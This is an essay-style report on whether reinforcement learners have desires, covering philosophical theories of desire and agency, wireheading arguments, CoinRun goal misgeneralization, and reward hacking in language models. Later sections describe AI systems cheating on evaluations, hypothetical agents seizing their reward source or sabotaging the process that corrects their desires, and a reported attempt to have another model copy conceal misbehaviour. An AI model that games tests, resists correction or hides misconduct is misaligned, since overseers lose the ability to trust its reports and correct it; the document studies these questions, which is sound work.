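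This is a strong argument against reading goals directly from behaviour. It is weaker against theories that look at how a system works, because an engineer can inspect the table learner and find the number that makes it press the lever. Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary but leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. One candidate is usefulness in prediction, which would favour treating a chess program as an agent and explaining a rock's motion by gravity.

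### Desire as reward

The theory most favourable to the idea that reinforcement learners have desires comes from Timothy Schroeder, who later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. They looked for a common cause in the brain of the things people associate with desire, such as action, pleasure and attention. They concluded that it was the system that releases dopamine and drives learning from reward. In their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers this kind of learning.

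Pober retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward and Juan wanted it, probably because he wanted his partner's approval. The desire is the lasting organisation in his brain that would produce the signal if the smile came, not the brief signal itself, so Juan keeps the desire while he is asleep.

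This theory handles some cases that trouble the action theory. Radioman has no desire for radios to be on, because nothing indicates that a playing radio triggers learning in him. Someone can also want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, since good news can produce a learning signal even when her actions did not cause it. But Pober mentions a modified Radioman whose reward system responds to radios in the right way and who is otherwise unchanged, and the theory seems to imply that he does want radios to be on.

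Whether a machine has desires depends largely on what counts as representing something. Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, argues that some reinforcement learners could have desires without emotions or any disposition to move a body, provided that they can represent what they desire. An animal's brain both recognises food and produces the learning signal, but in a typical machine a separate program checks whether a pellet has arrived and sends the learner a number. The table learner therefore receives a reward but may not represent the pellet. If we count the checking program as part of the system, something in the system does detect pellets and use them to drive learning. Whether the system has a desire can therefore depend on where we draw its boundary, a choice that Abel and colleagues describe. The planner is a better candidate wherever we draw the boundary, because it represents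 pellets and records how rewarding they are.

The theory also makes desire depend on a continuing ability to learn. Engineers often stop updating a system once it performs well enough. If AlphaZero no longer produces learning signals, then according to the theory it has lost any desire to win that it had, even though it plays exactly as it did before. Schroeder and Arpaly could accept this, since their theory doesn't define desire by behaviour. But it means that people could not tell from AlphaZero's games whether it wanted to win.

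A related objection is that, on this theory, a creature could have desires without being able to act or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a creature that desires sunny days even though it feels no better when the sun comes out and has no tendency to do anything about the weather. Michael Bratman and others have found this hard to accept. Defenders reply that science can correct our ordinary ideas about what a thing essentially is, as it did when chemists found out what water was made of. That reply depends on neuroscience showing that action, pleasure and attention share a cause, because otherwise there would be no single system to identify with desire. Pober notes that researchers already dispute whether the brain circuits Schroeder chose calculate reward.

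Pober accepts the general approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong part of the reward system. The brain tracks both the reward it receives and the reward it expects, and their theory identifies desire with the reward received. Pober describes Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of frog legs but tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child and buys one with his mouth watering, but finds it much too sweet. According to the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that people often misunderstand their own desires, and that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Pober grants that they can say this, but thinks it explains desires other than the ones Marge and Homer seem to have.

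Pober's main argument is that a desire has to exist before the action it causes, whereas a reward arrives afterwards. He cites a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got apple juice for pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first, the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the juice, but later they responded to the light instead. The temporal-difference rule predicts this shift. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, a trained monkey's expectation rises from 0 to 1 when the light appears, so the prediction error is 1. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 matches the expectation, so the error is 0. The expectation is therefore active when the monkey reaches for the lever, and Pober identifies the desire for juice with that expectation.

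Arpaly and Schroeder considered this possibility but rejected it because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in what the person who has them should do. Someone may both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be. If the morning is grey, she should give up the belief, but the desire would give her a reason to change the weather if she had a machine that could.

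The disagreement affects how we should judge people with addictions. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that drugs make the brain expect more reward than it will receive, so the drug's pull is stronger than the person's desire for it. They think this makes the person less blameworthy. If expected reward is desire, as Pober argues, the extra pull is part of the desire and this particular excuse fails.

Pober's version fits reinforcement learning closely, because a learned value is an estimate of future reward. The table learner's value for the lever seems to qualify, but the table learner still has trouble meeting the condition about representation. Pober requires an expectation about a particular thing, linked in the system to the cues that predict it, and the table learner links the lever only to an amount of reward.

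People also come to want new things for their own sake. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes a fan of the Detroit Lions football team who started with an innate liking for athletic displays and for time with Dad and friends. Through these, the team itself became a source of reward. But Sripada argues that the underlying standard stays fixed, because a learner cannot use value learning to revise the standard by which it learns. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) raises a related problem for anyone who identifies reward with acquired goals: if people acquire their goals by learning, that learning already needed a target. This regress doesn't arise for Sripada's fan, whose learning starts from innate rewards. The table learner has no comparable process of attachment, so it can learn new ways to earn its rewards, but nothing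 new becomes a reward in its own right.

### Habits and goals

The table learner and the planner may press the lever equally often while nothing changes. Psychologists distinguish the corresponding kinds of control in animals with an outcome-devaluation test. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpleasant away from the lever, for example by making the animal ill after it eats. When the animal returns, the lever delivers nothing, so the animal cannot learn by pressing that the lever now leads to unpleasant food. An animal that presses to get the food should now press less, while one that presses out of habit will continue. Rats can do either, and long training tends to make the habit more likely.

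The two programs show why this works. Suppose a pellet has been worth 1 and resting is worth 0. The table learner stores a value of 1 for pressing. The planner stores separately that pressing leads to a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. Now suppose both get a spoiled pellet away from the lever, with a reward of −1, and the planner revises its value for pellets to −1. The next time the planner considers the lever, it predicts a pellet, calculates that pressing is worth −1, and rests. The table learner still stores a value of 1 for pressing, so it presses.

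It would need to get spoiled pellets from the lever itself before it stopped. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate would fall from 1 to 0.8 after one such pellet, to 0.62 after two, and below zero after seven.

Dung calls the planner's method goal-directed control and treats it as a high level of goal-directedness. The table learner's method is habitual control. Dung adds that nobody knows how common goal-directed control is among animals.

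Failing the test doesn't always show that an animal lacks desires, because the experimenter may have changed how good the food would be without the animal finding out. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* illustrates this with children who become grumpy instead of hungry when they miss a meal, and are then amazed by their appetite at the first bite. Such children may already know how to get food. For the same reason, an experimenter may need to let an animal taste the food while the animal is in its new state, before the test.

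AlphaZero would give a mixed result, because it plans over the next part of the game and uses something more like habit for the rest. Suppose engineers changed the rules after training so that the usual winner lost, but left the program's learned estimates as they were. Near the end of a game, its search would reach finished positions and score them by the new rules, so it would start choosing moves that lose under the old ones. In the opening, the search would stop long before the end of the game and rely on the old estimates, so AlphaZero would keep building positions that favored it under the old rules.

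| Case | Acts to bring about a result | Acts on beliefs about means | Talk of goals helps predict it | The result drives its learning | Responds to devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Barely | No | No |
| Table learner | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the boundary | Only after new rewards |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Within its search | Yes | At most during training | Partly |
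| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for habits |

Learning from reward does not explain most of these differences. The table learner and the planner both learn from reward, but only the planner acts on beliefs about means. A planner that was given its goal as a written description, and never had a reward signal, would fail only the column about learning. So the argument's second step is strongest under the reward theory. Under the other theories, how a system uses what it has learned matters more.

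### Agency and acting for reasons

Philosophers often connect desires with agency, since agents act to get what they want. Butlin starts from a theory by Fred Dretske, in which learning turns a mere response into an action. A bird that finds red pellets good to eat learns to peck when it sees one. Its brain already had a state that indicated red pellets, and learning gave that state control over pecking because it indicated them. A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates low temperatures, but its designer connected that state to the heater.

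Butlin also requires the learning to be sensitive to how one action prepares for another. The table learner meets this requirement by passing credit back to earlier actions, and the planner and AlphaZero meet it by looking ahead. A planner whose programmer supplied the whole model would not be an agent in Butlin's account, because it would have learned nothing.

For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to act as it does. He holds that a trained system remains an agent after its engineers stop it from learning, since past learning still explains its actions. On this view AlphaZero with fixed settings is an agent, even though the reward theory would give it no desires. Butlin also thinks that a perfect copy of a living adult that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent, however normally it behaved. Someone who finds that impossible to believe will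 want to define agency by what a system can do now.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He adds that we may reasonably describe those that use a model to search forward as acting for reasons. The planner represents the fact that pressing the lever leads to a pellet. Given its goal, that fact counts in favour of pressing, and the planner presses because of it. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, discusses the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's suggestion that the standard account of human action leaves out this kind of knowledge, namely people's knowledge of how to bring about the consequences of what they do.

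Dung objects that Butlin has only described goal-directed control and relabeled it as acting for reasons. A person's brain calculates how to move an arm without the person being aware of it, and we would not normally say that the person had reasons for each of those calculations. Dung thinks that reasons require beliefs that can combine with many different motives and change with new evidence. He suggests that a system may also have to reflect on its reasons and be able to approve or reject them, which the lever-pressing planner can't do.

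Dung's standard is reasonable for intentional action in the fullest sense, but too strict as a test for desire. A toddler who wants a biscuit may never have considered whether that is a good reason to climb onto the table. The planner could want pellets in a similarly unreflective way. Whether desires can be inferred from agency also depends on how agency is defined. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, include action grounded in beliefs and desires among their three criteria for agency, so anyone who uses their definition must show that a machine has desires before calling it an agent.

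### Does desire need feeling?

None of these machines obviously feels anything, and some philosophers think that they therefore have no desires. In a pleasure-based theory, to desire tea is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has tea and displeasure when it seems that one doesn't. Galen Strawson supports the theory by imagining creatures that have feelings about what happens but cannot act. They would seem to want the things that pleased them, even though they could never try to get them. Under this theory, the planner would have no desires unless it could feel pleasure, however well it planned.

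*Pleasure and Desire* says that most philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, so that pleasures are experiences a person wants to have or continue. It argues against this view because pleasure carries information about what is good for an animal, and this information guides the animal's decisions and learning. Whether desire or pleasure is explained first makes a large difference for machines. If desire consists of dispositions to feel, a machine must be capable of feeling before it can want anything. If pleasure depends on desire, a machine that wanted things might therefore be capable of pleasure. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) develops this second possibility from Schroeder's view that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. A machine with desires could perhaps track such increases without bodily sensations.

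The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting and liking can occur separately in the brain. Wanting motivates an animal to get something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually occur together, but *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reports that they depend on different brain networks and chemical messengers. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats deprived of their dopamine reward systems could still enjoy tastes. In addiction, the motivation to take a drug can far exceed the pleasure it brings.

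These findings count against Carolyn Morillo's proposal that desires are episodes of pleasure, which she identified with dopamine release. They are weaker evidence against the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. A defender could say that the rats still wanted sweet food, because they would have enjoyed it, and had lost only the ability to act on the desire. The findings also don't show that wanting can occur without any feeling, since someone with an addiction may get little pleasure from a drug and still feel a strong craving for it. Berridge's work does establish that a system can have either enjoyment or motivation with little of the other, so a machine that cannot enjoy anything might still want something.

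In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk from May 2026, Butlin asks what a machine would need to have valenced experiences, conscious experiences that feel good or bad. He looks for states that evaluate something, such as a current action, a stimulus or an imagined scene, and that motivate a response that makes sense only as an evaluation of it. For example, a person who touches a bruise and finds it painful stops touching it. By contrast, a driver who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning responds to the junction without evaluating it. Butlin tentatively adds that these states should feed into further thought instead of causing actions directly. The states must also be conscious, which is a separate problem.

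Butlin says that feeling motivated to do something is not a valenced experience. He compares such feelings to the outputs of DQN, the Atari player, which are estimates of how much reward each action will bring. He makes the comparison because these estimates come at the end of evaluation and lead straight to a choice. The same would be true of the table learner's numbers. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, uses a network to evaluate possible future positions, and these evaluations affect which move it makes. They come closer to meeting Butlin's conditions, and they need no reward signal while the program is playing.

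The reward signal is unlikely to give a machine pleasure. In ordinary model-free training, a network processes an input and produces an action, and the reward changes the network's settings only afterward. If any experience of the input would have to occur during that processing, the reward comes too late to make the input feel good or bad. Butlin allows for exceptions, since some systems receive past rewards as input, along with past observations and actions, and can use them in choosing what to do next.

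One might object that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because only living things have to maintain themselves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly holds that current artificial intelligence has acquired preferences but no inherent values. These arguments would rule out felt desires in machines only if feeling depended on having a life to maintain. Butlin points out that animals have good and bad experiences related to reproduction, which does nothing to keep the individual animal alive. He also argues that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and that a machine could in principle reproduce the processes underlying an animal's feelings without being alive.

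## Does the system come to want the reward itself?

The claim that reward acts like a desire is ambiguous. The system may come to want the reward signal, or the signal may shape what the system wants without being wanted itself. Suppose a father gives his daughter a sweet whenever she puts her toys away. She may learn to tidy up for the sweets, or she may come to like a tidy room and carry on after the sweets stop. De Font-Reaulx describes a similar tension between two demands on reward. Reward has to provide the signal that changes the learner, which suggests something simple and innate, but it should also be what the learner is ultimately trying to achieve.

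Whether a system wants the reward itself matters most once it understands where the reward comes from. If it wants the reward signal, it has a reason to take control of the source. Researchers call doing so wireheading, after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. A system that wants something else, such as tidy rooms, has no obvious reason to do this.

### Reward as a shaper of wants

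*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. A person like this would rather get the brain's reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza without that reward. Turner thinks that training on reward does not generally produce such systems.

His reason is that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it. Someone going out for pizza might think that it will be fun to see her friends, that the shop is nearby, and that it is time to take out her wallet. When she takes a bite, her brain releases reward, and she becomes more likely to think and act in those ways in similar situations. If none of her thoughts was about reward, this doesn't strengthen a desire for reward. If she had been thinking about how the pizza would activate her reward circuits, that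 thought would have become stronger too, and she would have come to want reward for its own sake slightly more.

Turner applies this to a machine that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. Eventually the machine works out what the button does and could press it itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because past rewards have strengthened decisions about rubbish. The machine may know that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future, but this gives it no reason to start. It even has a reason to refuse, because if it came to care only about the button, it would leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that the machine might still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing what it wants. It would then be protecting its interest in rubbish, though an observer might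 think it was after the reward.

Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but those systems need not want reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red one, a system that seeks red things will do as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. These examples don't establish how often selection for reward does produce a desire for it.

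Some learning methods have been proven to eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if such a proof applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world for cocaine, as long as the drug was rewarding enough. The proofs assume conditions that real learners don't meet, such as exploring thoroughly enough to find every large reward. A robot couldn't explore that thoroughly, because trying every possible action even once would soon destroy it.

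Turner limits his argument to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly, although he expects its main lessons to apply more widely. He also expects intelligent systems to acquire some weaker desire for reward alongside their other desires. People may be an example. Turner thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. That choice comes close to failing his own test, though he is unsure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

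### A planner with editable desires

The distinction is easier to see in model-based systems. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes divides such a system into a planner, which understands the world and acts on its desires, and a "demon" that edits those desires. The planner starts with no desires. The demon understands nothing about the world, but it can access the reward signal and the planner's evaluation of how well things are going.

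If the planner gives an event 10 points of desirability and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about. After many such corrections, the planner's desires roughly match the rewards it has received. The planner can't look up the reward for something that hasn't happened, so it has to find out by experience, like someone who expects to be bored by a film the second time but enjoys it more than the first.

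In ordinary engineering terms, the planner's desires are its learned predictions of reward, and the demon is the learning rule that corrects them. The system as a whole tends towards more reward, but the planner pursues the things it has learned to find desirable, which might include clean floors or the company of friends. So it can be correct to describe the whole system as a reward maximiser even if the planner never thinks about reward.

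A planner that learned about the demon could also have desires about it. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain slowly changed his favourite ice cream from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects a planner would, by default, try to sabotage the demon to keep its present desires. This is nearly the opposite of wireheading, since the planner would be acting against the process that uses the reward signal.

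But the planner could come to want the reward signal as well. If it was thinking about the signal when an unexpected reward arrived, that thought might get some of the credit. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, which excludes all other desires. He suspects that almost everyone has the weak drive, because people want to feel good but also care about other things.

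### Why a late idea may get no credit

A child learns that sweets are rewarding long before she learns that her brain contains a reward signal. Byrnes thinks this order matters because the brain learns only from errors in predicting reward. If sweets already predict the reward, no error remains that would teach her to want the reward signal itself. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

Let cue A be the thought of a sweet and cue B the thought of the reward signal. Each has a weight, w, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the cues that are present. After every trial, the simple value rule from the start of the report adjusts the weight of each cue that was present:

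w ← w + α(r − total prediction).

Suppose that the reward is 1 and that A already has a weight of 1. When B first appears alongside A, the prediction is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 0 and B gains nothing. This will be true on every later trial, however often the two cues appear together. Other histories give different results. With α = 0.5 and both weights starting at 0, they are:

| History | Final weight of A | Final weight of B |
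|---|---|---|
| A alone until it fully predicts a reward of 1, then A with B | 1 | 0 |
| A alone for two trials, then A with B | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| A with B from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A alone until it fully predicts a reward of 1, then A with B for a reward of 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last case, the reward is larger than A predicts, so B gains weight even though it arrived late. Blocking can therefore prevent a system from coming to want its reward signal just by learning that the signal exists. It would do little to protect a system that tried the button once and got far more reward than usual. Turner advises keeping the button away from a system until it can understand what pressing it would do, much as parents should keep cocaine away from babies.

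The effect also depends on how well the earlier cue predicts reward. Suppose that sweets are rewarding only when the child is hungry, which is half the time, and that she thinks of the signal only then. The sweet alone cannot predict both outcomes, so errors continue. Each unexpected reward strengthens both cues, and each missing reward weakens only the sweet. The sweet's weight approaches 0 and the signal's approaches 1, because only those weights predict every trial correctly. An idea of the reward signal could gain weight in this way wherever more ordinary ideas predict reward badly.

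Byrnes gives another reason to doubt that a system would come to want the reward itself. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, the system's experience of the reward signal comes slightly too late to receive much. However, an earlier thought that the signal was about to come might still receive credit.

### The case for reward as the target

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have reason to take control of its reward. People send a reward to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every satisfactory event the agent has learned from came with a reward.

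Cohen and Hutter explain the problem for general readers in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. So far, the reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. When it does, the reward matches the paper. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

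The agent has a reason to run the test because it takes little effort and could lead to much more reward. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If reward depends on the camera image, a piece of paper showing 1 would bring an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in total. Even an agent that gave this possibility a 1% chance would expect to gain about 4 by finding out. With only 10 steps left, it would expect to gain 0.04, which might not justify the effort of finding some paper. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or concern only for the near future, as a possible way to avoid the problem. They also discuss imitation, but they have concerns about all the remedies they consider.

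Cohen and Hutter think an agent that succeeded would then use as much energy as it could get to protect the camera from damage by people, asteroids and cosmic rays, and that a powerful enough agent would leave none for humanity.

Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Three concern the agent's abilities. It must form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, understand when the benefits of learning outweigh the drawbacks, and be able to beat weaker opponents. Another is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably interfere with its reward unless there is a theoretical reason why it couldn't. The other two are that the agent gives up little by testing its hypotheses, and that it has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward depends on the physical signal. Cohen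 accepts that a program that had only encountered chess might have such a bias, because "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis for it than one about a computer's memory.

Cohen also answers the objection that successful systems may not be trying to get reward at all. To do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, a system has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what brings reward and its later ones to get as much as possible. A system that succeeds at many such tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately. Cohen thinks it would use this strategy elsewhere too, because it had found it effective.

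The example shows that a very adaptable system needs this ability. But a person can play a new game for points all evening without caring about points the next morning. The system might likewise pursue the score only because it wants to do well at whatever game it is given. Cohen could reply that a system trained on nothing but reward has nothing else to care about. He thinks people are a poor guide to how such a system would behave because they have inborn desires, such as sexual attraction.

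The disagreement depends on several assumptions about how the system works:

- **How it chooses.** Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that picks actions by predicting reward and treats the source of reward as an open question. Turner considers a policy made up of whatever past reward has strengthened. Byrnes's planner predicts reward too, but through desires attached to particular ideas, such as a clean floor.
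- **Whether it will run the test.** An agent that wants reward should find out where reward comes from if the test is cheap. A system that wants clean floors may avoid a test that could change what it wants.
- **What it finds plausible at the start.** Cohen needs the agent to take the physical signal seriously as a possible goal. Turner expects earlier and more familiar ideas to have taken hold by then.
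- **Whether it keeps learning.** Cohen accepts that his argument fails for an agent that has stopped learning, because it can no longer discover anything about its reward.

An engineer could build either kind of system. An agent that explicitly predicts reward and keeps investigating its source fits Cohen's description, while a simple policy fits Turner's. It is harder to say which description fits a policy complex enough to learn and plan for itself. Model-free training could in principle produce such a policy, and the training method alone would not determine whether its plans aimed at reward.

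### What the CoinRun agents learned

CoinRun, a simple video game, provided early experimental evidence that a system can learn from reward and end up with a different goal. The player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

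The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

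Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. The original training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level, since it always reached both together.

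Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's policy, which chose its actions, separately from the component that estimated value. Across 950 images, the value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the reward was for the coin, the value estimates were highest near the wall, and the policy moved the agent right. If desire is the same thing as expected reward, the agent wanted to be at the wall even while it was running through it.

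In another game, the agent got a reward only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Langosco and colleagues also needed to distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one with no goal. They compared how probable a system's behaviour would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following a fixed rule for responding to its observations. The system counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward and its behaviour is more probable under the first assumption. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. For a system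 that moved at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674.

The CoinRun results are good evidence against the idea that training on reward automatically makes reward the goal. They also weaken the argument that a system trained only on reward would have nothing else to care about, since these agents learned a tendency to run to the right. But the agents saw only images of the game and could neither observe the reward nor interfere with it. The experiment therefore could not test what a system would do once it understood where its reward came from.

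### Do language models seek the score?

Large language models have information about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, because some of the text they have learned to predict is about machines that maximise reward. Turner's original argument relied on systems learning about rubbish before they learned about reward, and he said he had not analysed training that starts from a language model. In such a model, the idea of a high score may already be active when the first reward arrives. No earlier cue would then block it, so it could receive some of the credit.

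Developers usually reward these models for something they can measure, such as whether a computer program passes a test, because they can't directly measure everything they want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes reward hacking as finding an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well. A model can do this whether it wants the score or has just learned a habit that raises it.

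The same report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an example that looks like habit. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI traced this to training for a "Nerdy" persona, in which answers that mentioned such creatures got higher scores than similar answers that didn't. OpenAI then used some of the resulting answers to train new models, which spread the habit. In MIRI's account, the models need not have thought about their scores. The reward gave them an odd taste for mentioning these creatures, much as it gave the CoinRun agents a tendency to run right.

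Other cases look more deliberate. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems usually found such tricks by accident, while recent models often reason about how an evaluation works and then choose to get a high score in a way they were not supposed to. Some of these strategies take several steps.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but did not publish the rate. OpenAI also acknowledged in its documentation that Sol had cheated on tasks, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

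The cheating was extensive enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person, before the model's success rate falls to 50%. For Sol, the answer depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
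| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

This is strong evidence that Sol sometimes pursued a successful result at the expense of the task METR had set, but weaker evidence that it wanted reward. METR was evaluating a finished model, so cheating did not produce a reward signal that would train it further. A learned tendency to pass tests would explain the behaviour without any desire for the signal. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the model a test that a wrong answer can pass, and vary what the model believes will happen to its result.

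| What the model wants | It believes the result will be used in training | It is certain the result won't be used in training |
|---|---|---|
| To do the task properly | Solves the task | Solves the task |
| To pass the test | Exploits the flaw if that is easier | Exploits the flaw if that is easier |
| To get the reward signal | Exploits the flaw if that is easier | Has no reward-based reason to exploit it |

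Even this experiment would depend on the model believing what the researchers told it. METR's evaluation was not designed to make the comparison, because it focused on what Sol could do rather than what it was trying to do. METR also notes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the evaluation software can affect how often a model cheats. Some cheating may therefore reflect unclear instructions about what the model is allowed to do.

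Smaller experiments suggest that the tendency to exploit tests varies between models and is often narrow. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that reinforcement learning taught a model many ways to exploit tests and gave it "some light drive" to use them instead of making an honest attempt. The model sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar settings, but its behaviour generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward where they were fairly easy to get.

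EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable flaw. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn to exploit these flaws through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise this behaviour from one coding problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples, GPT-OSS models generalised it much more readily. If the same kind of training can produce a broad tendency in one model family and a narrow one in another, then what a model comes to want depends partly on what it learned before the rewards began.

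METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But if future models cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It noted that Sol already reasoned about its evaluation environment, and that incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

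## Why would a system that chooses its own data need something like curiosity?

A language model in its first stage of training learns from whatever text its developers give it, but a robot that learns from its own activity has to decide where to go and what to look at. It can't explore everything, so it must rank its options before it knows what they contain. According to the third step of the argument for motivation, this ranking requires something like curiosity.

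Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that a self-learning system must choose its data as well as find patterns in it, as a scientist chooses experiments and a baby chooses toys.

Engineers can make some of these choices for the system. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of roboticists who teach a robot grammar by starting with very short sentences and adding complications later. This is practical for one or two tasks, but a robot that learned throughout its life might face thousands. Engineers also often misjudge which version of a task will be easier for a robot.

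### When random exploration is enough

The simplest way for a system to choose its data is at random, and sometimes this works. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, points out that AlphaZero learned chess with no reward except winning. So a system can generate its own data through self-play without a reward for learning or surprise.

Chess makes this easier because both players can see the whole board, and a game averages about 40 moves a side, so a result always arrives fairly soon. In the natural world, an animal sees only part of its surroundings, and food or danger turns up rarely among many other sensations.

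Nagel's example of a harder game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a labyrinth of 99 rooms. To reach the first reward, a key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps, where a step is a single action.

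If a random player had a one in ten chance of getting past each of the five obstacles, it would get past all of them once in 100,000 tries, because the probabilities multiply. Salimans and Chen also use a simpler problem, in which a blind system walks along a cliff. At each point, one of its two actions takes it forward and the other makes it fall and start again. The only reward is at the end. A cliff with 20 choices takes about a million random tries, and one with 30 takes about a billion.

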